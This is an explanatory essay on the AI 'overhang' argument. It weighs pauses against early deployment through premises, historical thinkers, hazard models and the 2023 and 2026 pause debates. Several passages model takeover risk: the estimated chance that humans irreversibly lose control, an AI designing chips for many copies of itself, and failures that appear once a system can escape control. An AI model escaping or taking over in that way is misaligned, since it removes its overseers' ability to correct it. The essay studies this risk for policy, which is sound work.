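# When does deploying weak versions of a technology early reduce later risk?

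## What the overhang argument claims

Proponents of the overhang argument claim that withholding a weak version of a technology can make the strong version more dangerous, because the means to build the strong version keep accumulating in the meantime and then come into use all at once. They most often apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), usually to object to a pause, but the same reasoning applies to gene drives, vaccines or self-driving cars.

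The standard picture of an overhang comes from *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a post by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI develops. In its scenario, governments everywhere ban progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train systems with far more computing power than before, and capabilities rise rapidly until they rejoin the old trend. Safety researchers get less time with cutting-edge models than they would have had without the ban, and the public gets less time to adjust to one level of AI before the next arrives.

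Suppose that the computing power a developer can afford for one training run doubles every year, that nothing else affects progress, and that the strong version is five doublings away. The effect of a five-year ban then depends on how fast developers increase the computing power they use once the ban ends.

| | Strong version arrives | Climb from weak to strong takes |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | year 5 | 5 years |
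| Ban, then full catch-up | year 5 | almost no time |
| Ban, then partial catch-up | year 7 | 2 years |
| Ban, then no catch-up | year 10 | 5 years |

The ban does not make the strong version arrive sooner in any row, so any harm from an overhang must come from the shorter time between the weak and strong versions. With no catch-up, the ban only delays the technology, and the overhang argument gives no reason to oppose it. Partial catch-up is harder to judge because the strong version arrives two years later, but people get three fewer years of practice with weaker versions first.

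### Hardware, algorithms and unused ability

An overhang is a gap between what a technology is now and what it could quickly become, created when some inputs grow while someone holds the technology back. Not everyone uses the word this way. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that some of the writer's friends gave different definitions of "hardware overhang" when asked. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which the post calls a useless notion. Almost any amount of hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the statement means little unless someone specifies the methods.

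A hardware overhang, or compute overhang, is computing power that already exists and could go to stronger AI as soon as software or rules allow. The older sense of the term, described in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, concerns software. By the time someone writes the software for the first powerful system, there is enough hardware to run many copies, so one system quickly becomes many. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made a similar argument in 2010, and it doesn't involve a ban. The newer sense concerns hardware that labs aren't permitted to use for stronger AI. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures this overhang by how far leading labs could quickly scale up their training runs if they wanted to and the rules let them.

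An algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that researchers know, or could easily find, but have not yet applied to the strongest systems. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the result, in which new algorithms suddenly get far more out of existing computers. A ban on large training runs would also build up an algorithmic overhang if it left researchers free to think and publish.

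Capability overhang is ability that an existing model has but that its users or makers have not yet drawn out. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares subscribers on one paid plan and finds that a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. This kind of overhang fits poorly with the other two because it can form without anyone holding anything back, and people can close it by using what they already have. OpenAI also argues for closing it to raise productivity, not to reduce risk.

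### Deploying, hurrying and declining to pause

People in this debate often conflate three decisions: deploying a weak version for real use now, developing the strong version faster, and declining to pause, which leaves the pace unchanged.

Deploying AI models and training stronger ones can happen separately. A lab can keep training stronger models without releasing them, and a rule that stops only deployment would allow this. AI Impacts notes that labs can go on learning from training itself. An interviewee whose views Reed summarises thinks that society could spend years learning to use existing AI systems even if all new training stopped. Evidence that a public release taught useful lessons therefore supports releasing models, but it doesn't support developing their successors faster and is compatible with pausing that development.

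Some of the benefits do not require release, since labs could share models privately with safety researchers. Preparing the wider society does seem to need widespread use, though frightening demonstrations might partly substitute for it.

Whether a pause creates an overhang also depends on what it restricts. A cap on the size of training runs is the central case, because chips and methods can keep improving while the cap is in place. A policy that makes computing power more expensive or slows the spread of ideas limits those inputs too, so it is less likely to create an overhang. For this reason, AI Impacts calls the general claim that slowing AI creates an overhang "far too strong".

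### The six premises

The full argument, from "waiting is dangerous" to "deploy the weak version early", needs six premises.

1. *Build-up premise*: inputs to the strong version keep growing while the weak one stays on the shelf. This is false if the restraint starves the inputs too. AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for the more specialised chips called TPUs, so AI Impacts expects a ban on AI progress to slow the hardware as well.

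2. *Catch-up premise*: once the restraint ends, progress is faster than it would otherwise have been. This is false if the rules loosen slowly or never, if investors and skilled people have drifted away, or if developers cannot skip steps. A training run of 10²⁸ operations should go better for a lab that did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier.

3. *Speed premise*: the same gain in capability is more dangerous when it comes quickly. This is false if the danger depends only on the level reached, or if people can prepare just as well before the climb as during it.

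4. *Transfer premise*: what people learn from the weak version protects against the strong one. This is false if the strong version fails in ways that the weak one never shows, and worse than false if years of good behaviour from the weak one breed misplaced trust.

5. *Containment premise*: the weak version does limited harm, and its makers can withdraw it. This is false if it spreads by itself, if someone steals or copies it, or if so many people come to depend on it that nobody dares withdraw it.

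6. *Pull-forward premise*: early deployment does not bring the strong version closer by more than its lessons are worth. This is false if revenue, investment and user data from the weak version flow straight into building the next one.

Build-up and catch-up by themselves show only that a pause helps less than it seems to. A five-year ban that delays the strong version by only two years is still a delay. To show that the pause does harm overall, the argument also needs a strong form of the speed premise, in which the harm from the quick climb outweighs the benefits of the remaining delay and the preparation done during the ban. The speed premise usually depends on transfer, since the main complaint about a quick climb is that it leaves too little time to study the systems in between.

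Supporters of restraint accept that this can happen. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues for putting the world in a position to slow AI down, but lists among the possible harms an overhang in which built-up progress hits a civilisation that has not adapted to it.

Accepting that an overhang is harmful still leaves open what to do about it. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero describes a critical window, a range of capability just short of the dangerous level where preparation achieves most. A six-month pause that ends well before the window adds no time inside it, and any leftover overhang may carry developers through it slightly faster. A slowdown that starts before the window and lasts until its end does add time. Calero therefore accepts the claims about build-up, catch-up and speed, but concludes that restraint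 should last longer and adapt to the evidence. Longer restraint also has a drawback, because a growing overhang makes the capability ceiling cheaper to reach, so more actors can break through it and each has more to gain by doing so.

Containment and pull-forward support the case for early deployment but play no part in the case against a pause. The case for early deployment could hold even without build-up and catch-up, since a weak version is worth releasing if people would learn a lot from it and it would do little harm, whether or not anything is building up. Build-up and catch-up add a reason to think that waiting is itself risky.

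AI Impacts lists feedback loops through which AI progress feeds further progress (revenue, investment, talent, data, AI tools for researchers) and judges that on balance they speed progress up. If those loops are strong, a pause interrupts them and catch-up afterward will be weak. Early deployment also strengthens them, which puts the pull-forward premise in doubt. Anyone who believes that products drive progress therefore has reason to doubt two of the overhang argument's premises. The argument looks strongest for a technology whose inputs grow for reasons unrelated to the technology itself.

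### Collingridge and Wildavsky

The debate over early deployment is older than the term "overhang". In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to decide what to change. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but too much else has developed around the car for it to be changed easily.

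The dilemma of control gives reasons both for and against early deployment. If only real use reveals a technology's harms, people need to use a weak version to discover them in time. But real use also makes the technology hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control. A weak version released to reveal harms can attract such groups before anyone has learned from it. In that case, the containment premise fails even though the transfer premise holds. According to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), competition makes this worse because rivals put their effort into improving the path they share and stop looking for others.

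Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct, which favours small units, short lead times and low fixed costs. This advice supports a pilot scheme that its operator can switch off, but not a mass release whose users keep their own copies. Croy objects that nobody can identify the most correctable option without some forecast of what will go wrong, because if pollution was unforeseeable in 1908, so was the cost of monitoring it. The objection applies particularly to the containment premise, since calling a weak version safe to try is already a prediction.

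In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated days after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against error. He argued that people learn nothing without error, that first models are rarely reliable, and that fewer trials leave more mistakes uncorrected. His argument, which he meant for technology in general, is close to the transfer premise.

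In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent harms before they happen, with resilience, the capacity to recover from them. He argued that resilience is usually better, but agreed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. The letter has a similar reservation, that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond. Wildavsky also had a less famous reservation. He would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate the energy industry, because he wanted other energy sources to fall back on. His form of trial and error therefore requires survivable errors and available alternatives. The overhang argument applies this method to the weak version of a technology because an error with the strong version may leave nobody able to learn from it.

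### Hazard, state risk and step risk

Hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A steady hazard of 1% a month adds up to about a 45% chance of catastrophe over five years.

State risk is danger that accrues with time spent in a given condition, such as a particular level of technology. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid collision, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Step risk is danger that comes from advancing to a new level. Nick Bostrom used that term in his book *Superintelligence*, and Toby Ord calls it transition risk, according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the two to the risks facing a heart patient. Each untreated day carries a small risk of death, and these risks add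 up. The operation carries a large risk all at once, which might shrink if the patient waits for a better surgeon.

By the EA Forum's definition, the total risk of a step does not generally depend on how long the step takes. The speed premise implies that the technology in question is an exception, since five small steps, with time to learn after each, are supposed to be safer than one large one. But smaller steps also mean more months at the levels in between, and those months carry state risk. Calero mentions theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and the spread of dangerous abilities beyond the leading developers. A pause also carries state risk, since Bostrom counts longer exposure to the dangers of existing AI among the ways a pause could backfire. Going gradually is safer only if a month at a middle level reduces the risk of the next step by more than the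 state risk of that month.

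## Formal models: when is steady progress safer than waiting?

How the danger of a climb adds up depends on how fast it goes and on what people learn along the way. Adding up the hazard of every month from start to finish gives the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability that a catastrophe happens at some point is then

P = 1 − exp(−H).

The exponential comes from multiplying chances of survival. To get through a year, people have to survive each month in turn, and the product of many chances slightly below one approaches exp(−*H*). When *H* is small, *P* almost equals *H*, so an *H* of 0.1 gives a probability of 9.5%. As *H* grows, *P* levels off because it can't exceed 100%. An *H* of 1 gives 63%, and an *H* of 2 gives 86%. Since *P* always rises with *H*, comparing cumulative hazards is enough to rank two plans.

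### Ten levels in ten months

Suppose a technology must gain ten levels to go from its weak version to its strong one. Let the hazard in any month be c·v^p, where *v* is the number of levels gained that month, *c* is the hazard of gaining one level in a month, and *p* sets how sharply the hazard rises with speed. The model includes only step risk, the risk from gaining levels, so a month without progress adds no risk.

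A developer who gains one level a month for ten months accumulates a total hazard of 10c. Another developer waits nine months and gains all ten levels in the tenth, for a hazard of c·10^p. If *p* is 1, the two hazards are equal and waiting makes no difference. If *p* is 2, the hazard from waiting is 100c. With *p* at 2 and *c* at 0.01, the chance of catastrophe is about 10% for the steady developer and 63% for the one who waits.

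At a constant speed *v*, ten levels take 10/*v* months, so the cumulative hazard is 10*c*·*v*^(*p*−1). When *p* is 1, speed doesn't affect the total, because a faster climb is more dangerous per month but proportionally shorter. When *p* is below 1, a faster climb is safer. The speed premise therefore needs *p* above 1. *p* could exceed 1 if new systems interact in dangerous ways, or if a fixed number of inspectors can properly examine one new system a month but not ten.

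If *p* is above 1 and the schedule is fixed at ten months, an even pace is safest. For example, if *p* is 2, advancing three levels in one month and one level in another carries a total risk of 9c + c = 10c, while advancing two levels in each month carries a total risk of 8c.

Waiting can still be the better plan if people use the time to make each level safer, which lowers *c*. If the developer then rushes through ten levels in one month, with *p* at 2, the wait has to cut *c* tenfold, or by about 3.3 halvings, to match the steady climb. That rush is an extreme case. If the developer can manage only two levels a month, it waits five months and climbs for five, for a total risk of 20*c*, and halving *c* once is enough to match the steady climb. The number of halvings needed is (*p* − 1) times the base-2 logarithm of the catch-up speed in levels per month.

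| Levels a month after the wait | p | Cumulative hazard | Probability if c = 0.01 | Halvings of c needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any speed | 1 | 10c | 9.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 14c | 13% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 20c | 18% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 32c | 27% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 100c | 63% | 3.3 |

The comparison so far favours the waiting developer, since only that developer learns anything. Suppose instead that outside research makes every level safer by 8.3% a month, whatever the two developers do. The steady climb then carries a 6.5% risk whether *p* is 2 or 1. The late rush carries a 36% risk when *p* is 2. When *p* is 1, its risk is only 4.3%, lower than the steady climb's because all ten levels come after most of the research. So if speed does no harm of its own and safety knowledge arrives with time, waiting is safer even when learning is slow. Anyone arguing against waiting would then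 have to show that the knowledge comes from working with the intermediate levels.

State risk also changes the comparison, and it can favor waiting. Suppose each level adds 0.1 percentage points to the monthly hazard while the technology stays there. The steady developer spends ten months at an average of level five, which adds 0.05 to the cumulative hazard. The waiting developer spends nine months at level zero and one month moving through the remaining levels, which adds 0.005. Waiting at the bottom and then hurrying therefore keeps exposure low when danger grows with the level, but the best plan is to leave early if the bottom is already dangerous and the top is safe.

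### State risk and the economics of speed

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider that possibility for technology as a whole. They first assume that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Cumulative hazard is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Faster progress lowers this sum by shortening the time spent at each level, unless the hazard doesn't fall toward zero fast enough and the sum is infinite. In that case catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that, though a permanent one can sometimes make the sum finite and survival possible. Catastrophe is also certain if technology stays forever at a level with any hazard.

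The hazard may eventually fall because, as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk can rise at first and fall later, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. In the paper's illustration, today's hazard is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

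This result supports hurrying AI less than it may seem to, because it concerns an acceleration of everything that affects the hazard, including safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures keep improving on the same schedule as before. The acceleration reduces civilisation's chance of surviving forever from a positive probability to zero. If AI is advancing faster than laws, institutions and defences against misuse, the situation is closer to the counterexample than to the main model.

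For step risk, they assume the hazard rises with the speed of progress raised to a power, which plays the same role as *p* above. Without any policy response, acceleration lowers cumulative risk if the power is below 1, leaves it unchanged if the power is 1, and raises it if the power is above 1. They treat the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model as a case where the power is exactly 1. In that model, each new technology is a pull of the trigger, so faster progress changes when a catastrophe happens but not how likely it is.

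An ideal policy response loosens that condition. Acceleration then lowers step risk as long as the power stays below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard responds when people give up consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With the values from the paper's illustration of state risk, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. Faster progress exposes people to more danger at once, which makes a given safety measure more valuable. Testing wastewater for pathogens, for instance, protects against every biological experiment under way. The result does not hold for measures like laboratory protective equipment, which protects only the laboratory that uses it.

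The looser condition also covers only brief accelerations while society is already making sacrifices for safety, and it assumes a planner who weighs those sacrifices correctly. That last assumption is hard to accept, since the paper itself cites work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal.

In their revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth does not require trading safety for consumption. According to a passage that the business blog 2PM reproduces in *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises step risk when the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that each extra experiment in a given period adds more danger than the one before. The safest growth rate can then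 be finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

The ten-level example also shows that the safest pace depends on how dangerous it is to stay put compared with how dangerous it is to move. If every month of the climb adds a state hazard *s*, the same at every level, and *p* is 2, the total hazard is 10(s/v + c·v). This is smallest when *v* is the square root of s/c. With *c* at 0.01 and *s* at 0.04, the safest pace is two levels a month. If *s* falls to 0.0025, the safest pace falls to half a level a month.

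### A pause that teaches nothing

An overhang involves more than a choice of average speed, because a pause changes how fast developers go afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this for the period from the full automation of software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. In the model, this period takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Capability rises slowly for about a year and then rapidly, so three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Half the hazard on this path is state risk and half is step risk, which is proportional to speed, as when *p* is 1.

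Gan then models a 12-month pause in development at the very beginning and assumes that nobody learns anything during it. Even so, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe in the model by 4.7 percentage points.

Waiting a year lowers the cumulative hazard because of the overhang, the computing power that builds up during the pause. Computing power doubles every six months, so the lab restarts with four times as much. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the lab works at twice its old pace. Progress that would have taken 18 months then takes about 11, and the lab finishes only about five months late. The wait itself adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the lab's system is not yet very dangerous, but crossing the later, far more dangerous levels faster reduces it by 0.201.

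A later pause does worse because the lab waits with a more dangerous system in the world. The later the pause starts, the more risk it adds while it lasts, and this added risk climbs steeply, while the reduction in risk afterwards hardly changes. In the model, the two are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the total risk if no one learns anything from it.

The result also depends on step risk being proportional to speed. Gan warns that if step risk rises more than proportionally, the quick catch-up could add risk, and identifies this as the overhang worry. In a rough calculation with the model's formulas, if step risk rises with the square of speed and the hazards on the full-speed path stay the same, the 4.7-point fall becomes a rise of about 2.7 points. The fall becomes a rise when the exponent *p* passes about 1.6. So *p* above 1 is necessary for the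 overhang argument but not always sufficient, because the extra step risk must also outweigh the benefit of spending less time at dangerous levels.

Nobody has measured *p* for AI, and most of the other inputs are judgments too. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the even split between state and step risk. The paper also cites much lower risk estimates, including surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the other inputs stayed the same, the pause that produces no learning would lower it by about 1.2 percentage points.

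### What a pause has to teach

A real pause would presumably teach something, and learning soon matters more than the effects of catch-up. In Gan's model, safety knowledge scales down the hazard of every later system. If the lab afterwards repeats the path it would have followed, one more month of pause saves

learning per month × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still.

At the start of the climb, with safety research at its usual share of computing power, the value of a month is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. This value falls as the climb goes on and is negative after month 15.9, because by then the current system is itself dangerous and little of the climb is left for new knowledge to make safer.

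A 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 15% if the lab moves its research computing power into safety work and then resumes at its old pace, without catching up. After a year of hardware growth, that pace takes one eighth of the lab's computing power instead of half, and the lab could give the spare capacity to customers or to more safety research. If the lab does catch up after a similar pause, the remaining risk is 20%, but that pause also starts six weeks later, so speed may not explain the whole difference. A rule that limits developers' pace after a pause could keep an overhang from doing harm.

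The size of these benefits depends on a guess about how productive safety research is. Gan inferred the rate of learning from another AI Futures Project judgment, that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. The inferred rate removes 8.3% of all later hazard per month when safety research gets its usual share of computing power. The hazard then takes eight months to halve, or 2.9 months if safety research gets all the computing power. Nine months of waiting would therefore halve the hazard slightly more than once, or about three times with all computing power devoted to safety, compared with the 3.3 halvings that the ten-level rush with *p* at 2 needed.

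The same uncertainty limits what a regulator can promise. Gan asks when a regulator could guarantee both that monthly hazard never exceeds about 4.9% and that no milestone arrives more than 12 months late. Before any safety research, the final system's state hazard is 57 times that limit, so it has to halve almost six times, which takes 17 months even with the fastest possible learning. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's fitted rate, no rule can guarantee both. If it is at least 69% as productive, both can be met by doing safety research first and then advancing through the milestones at the old pace.

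These figures assume a form of the transfer premise, that lessons from early systems still protect against later ones. Gan also tries a version in which half the knowledge loses its value as systems get stronger, while stronger systems make safety research up to three times as productive. The best time to pause then moves from the start to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk, against 30% for pausing at the start, so mistiming the pause adds little risk compared with not pausing at all.

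In Bostrom's model, most of the learning about safety comes late. Before full human-level AI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker predecessors and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the system itself under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom expects a burst of very rapid safety progress lasting weeks to months, then about another year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In most of the scenarios, the best plan is to build the system, hold it back for months or a few years, and then deploy it. In several, it is also worth speeding up development beforehand to reach the burst sooner.

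Bostrom's model favours moving quickly partly because it counts the interests of people alive now, who on average have about 40 years left without advanced AI and might have some 1,400 with it. Some of them die during each year of delay, even if nothing goes wrong. A planner who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would wait longer. The best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. A short wait is better at either extreme, because the risk is soon low if progress is very fast and more time barely reduces it if progress is very slow.

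Bostrom's model gives little support to releasing weak versions early. In the model, researchers learn fastest by studying the strong system before release, which does not require public use. They also learn from weak predecessors, but more slowly. If Bostrom is right about when researchers learn fastest, a pause long before the dangerous system exists wastes time that would be much more useful later, and a rule that forces release as soon as the system exists removes that useful time.

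The best plan also changes when researchers can test the system as they go. Bostrom models crude tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. These tests can distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even so, launching if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing works better than any launch date fixed in advance.

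### Learning that needs users

Some harms show up only in ordinary use, and economists disagree about what this implies for the speed of adoption. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that might turn out to be disastrous. Businesses that adopt it may be unable to stop using it. Each month that passes without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe. In their model, the best policy is to adopt gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

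Joshua Gans replies in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) that whether waiting is safer depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn only by watching people use AI, waiting teaches them nothing, and faster adoption reveals the harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible, because people can then act on what they find. Gans's argument requires both the transfer and containment premises of the overhang argument, and Acemoglu and Lensman describe what happens when containment fails.

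We can calculate how much use this kind of learning takes. Suppose each use has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is then (1 − 1/100,000)^n, which is very close to exp(−n/100,000). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm, this has to fall to 5%, which is almost exactly exp(−3), so *n* has to be about 300,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of uses needed is three times the average number of uses per harm. Conversely, 300,000 uses without harm are good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. The same rule applies to how many miles a self-driving car has to drive to show that it is safe.

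A trial with 1,000 uses has only about a 1% chance of revealing such a harm, and running it for longer helps only if the number of uses grows. This supports Gans. But the rule specifies only the number of uses, not how quickly to reach it, and speed matters when people need time to respond. Suppose it takes a month to notice the first harm, trace its cause and withdraw the product. At 10,000 uses a month, reaching 300,000 uses takes two and a half years, and the month of delay adds 0.1 further harms on average. At 100,000 uses a month, it takes three months, and the delay adds one. At 10 million uses a month, it takes about a day, and the delay adds 100. For harms that people can survive and stop, an intermediate pace is best, and noticing and withdrawing a faulty product sooner allows a faster rollout.

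The calculation also assumes that everyone recognises the harm when it happens. If the same injury already occurs once in every 10,000 uses for other reasons, we would expect about 30 ordinary cases and three extra ones in 300,000 uses, too few extra cases to distinguish from chance variation. Even if we knew the ordinary rate exactly, it would take about 2.7 million uses for the expected excess to reach the upper end of normal chance variation. Subtle harms such as misplaced trust or slowly worsening judgment are probably also hard to distinguish from cases with other causes.

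Counting harms is no use for estimating the risk of a catastrophe that can't be repeated. After a million safe uses of a weak AI system, we can put a tight upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions, but not on the chance of a failure that appears only when a system is able to escape control.

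## Computing power that accumulates during a pause

The hardware version of the overhang argument began as a claim about when AI would arrive. In October 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a talk on what would follow if software rather than hardware was holding AI back. Sandberg summarised it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Some forecasters argued that Moore's law, the steady growth in the computing power that a given sum can buy, would bring cheap human-level processors by about 2040, and that human-level AI would follow within 30 years. Shulman and Sandberg doubted that good hardware would bring good software. Computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally large gain in machine intelligence. They suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights and slow experiments, which extra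 staff can't speed up much, so 10,000 researchers working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 working for ten.

If hardware is the bottleneck, developers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough machine. The AI uses nearly all their computing power, leaving little for extra copies, so further growth has to wait for more chips. If software is the bottleneck, chips keep improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas, which creates a hardware overhang in the older sense. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would begin at about the pace of Moore's law and a late one would be sharp. They found it hard to make a coherent case for AI that arrives late and grows smoothly.

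They thought a sharp takeoff was dangerous because it would leave most societies unprepared and reward whoever moved first. The two kinds of remedy were to develop AI sooner or to slow hardware progress, and Sandberg was doubtful about both. He argued that if the software limits were easy to remove, somebody would have removed them already. Deliberately slowing Moore's law was listed as a possible precaution, but Sandberg asked who would want to do it.

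Their argument assumes that the first human-level AI takes about as much hardware to run as its developers can afford. But today's AI takes far more computing power to train than to run. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' post on overhang guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. By that estimate, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. So there can be a hardware overhang even if AI arrives as early as the hardware allows.

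Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose building superhuman AI with current methods, use this point about spare training hardware in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* They are answering the argument, which OpenAI's Sam Altman also used in 2023, that AI should advance quickly so that the best systems always occupy most of the world's hardware. They add that intelligence may have thresholds. An AI that needs a large share of the world's chips might be clever enough to design algorithms and chips that soon support a thousand faster AIs. Their evidence for thresholds is that humans rose quickly compared with the pace of evolution, which is only an analogy. The point about spare hardware is stronger because it follows from how much computing power training requires. Both points count against the idea that hurrying prevents an overhang, though neither shows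 that a pause is safe.

### The 2023 dispute over a pause

In the pause version of the argument, the delay comes from a legal limit rather than a missing insight, so it can end on a date everyone knows in advance.

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Nora Belrose argued that it would backfire. Belrose said that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, had achieved little before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 because researchers had no general system to study. Belrose thought a pause would bring back those conditions, and that lifting the limits afterwards would make a fast takeoff more likely. Belrose also expected too few countries to join. The overhang was a secondary objection, though. Belrose put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 1–2%, and the chance that a successful global pause would lead to tyranny at roughly 30–40%.

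David Manheim, who favoured a negotiated moratorium on dangerous systems, agreed that pausing temporarily and then lifting every limit would make a fast takeoff more likely, but said nobody was proposing this. In the plan he described, governments would first monitor computing power and enforce existing laws, then negotiate a lasting regime that allowed only systems shown to be safe. Belrose answered that supporters' intentions don't guarantee that a temporary measure will lead to a lasting regime.

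Manheim was describing the plan, while Belrose was asking what happens if it fails. The size of the danger depends on how the cap ends. If it holds and nobody can evade it, the chips that accumulate in the meantime don't matter. But AI Impacts lists several ways a cap could end suddenly. It could expire, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after a rival's breakthrough. A fixed cap also becomes harder to enforce as the world's computing power grows. AI Impacts therefore prefers a cap that rises gradually, or safety audits of large training runs, to a cap that simply ends.

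The two sides also disagreed about whether labs would catch up after a pause or merely resume at their old pace. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and a thought experiment from AI Impacts helps to show where. Suppose a lab had used as much computing power to train a model in 2018 as OpenAI later used for GPT-4. If the 2018 model would have been almost as good, progress depends mainly on computing power, and labs could advance rapidly after a pause. If it would have been much worse, labs would first need to develop better methods and gain experience.

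How far a lab catches up after a pause also affects another common objection, that a lab which pauses alone loses its lead. If the lab catches up fully, it returns to where it would have been and keeps most of its lead. If it only resumes from where it stopped, it loses its lead but there is no overhang. Critics therefore can't make both objections at full strength, although each would partly apply if the lab partly caught up.

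Other supporters of a pause questioned whether computing power would build up, because weaker demand would mean less investment, fewer new chip factories and fewer new researchers. Much of the remaining work has to happen in a fixed order, so labs might need nearly as long to use up the overhang as they would have needed without a pause. An overhang also takes away little time for safety work unless labs use it up faster than the takeoff would have happened anyway. If the takeoff would have lasted only two years, labs would have to use up the overhang within months for much of that time to be lost.

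Critics replied that a cap on the largest training runs would leave most of the demand for chips intact. People would still buy graphics chips for video games, and companies would still need chips to run existing models for customers. In one critic's example of a three-year pause, three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would let the same money buy 64 times as much computing power. Equal progress in methods would raise the effective gain to 4,096 times, and doubling budgets every year would raise it to about 32,000 times.

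That figure is probably much too high. It assumes three new generations of chips in three years, although the two previous generations had arrived about two years apart. It also assumes that methods improve at full speed even though nobody can test them at the largest scale. But the critics' point about demand holds even with a much smaller figure. The more people use existing AI, the less a training cap reduces chip sales, so the premise that computing power builds up is more plausible if companies can keep selling existing AI during the pause.

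### Spare computing power in the 2026 proposals

The plans that appeared in 2026 assume rapid growth in computing power. In Gan's models it doubles every six months, a fourfold rise each year. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says that under Plan A, an international deal proposed by the AI Futures Project, the stock would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2040. In an older projection by the think tank CNAS, the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. That is also about fourfold a year, but it includes better methods as well as better chips. These are all assumptions or projections, and the CNAS figure describes growth without a cap. The 2023 dispute depended on how quickly computing power would grow under a cap, which nobody has been able to measure.

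In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the signatory Dean Ball, who says most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's.

A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described how companies could use the computing power freed by a limit on research to serve customers or study safety. The simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. A longer-lasting rule might reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models stronger. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the split. Companies would have to publish the safety work,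 so they would gain little by passing off other research as safety research.

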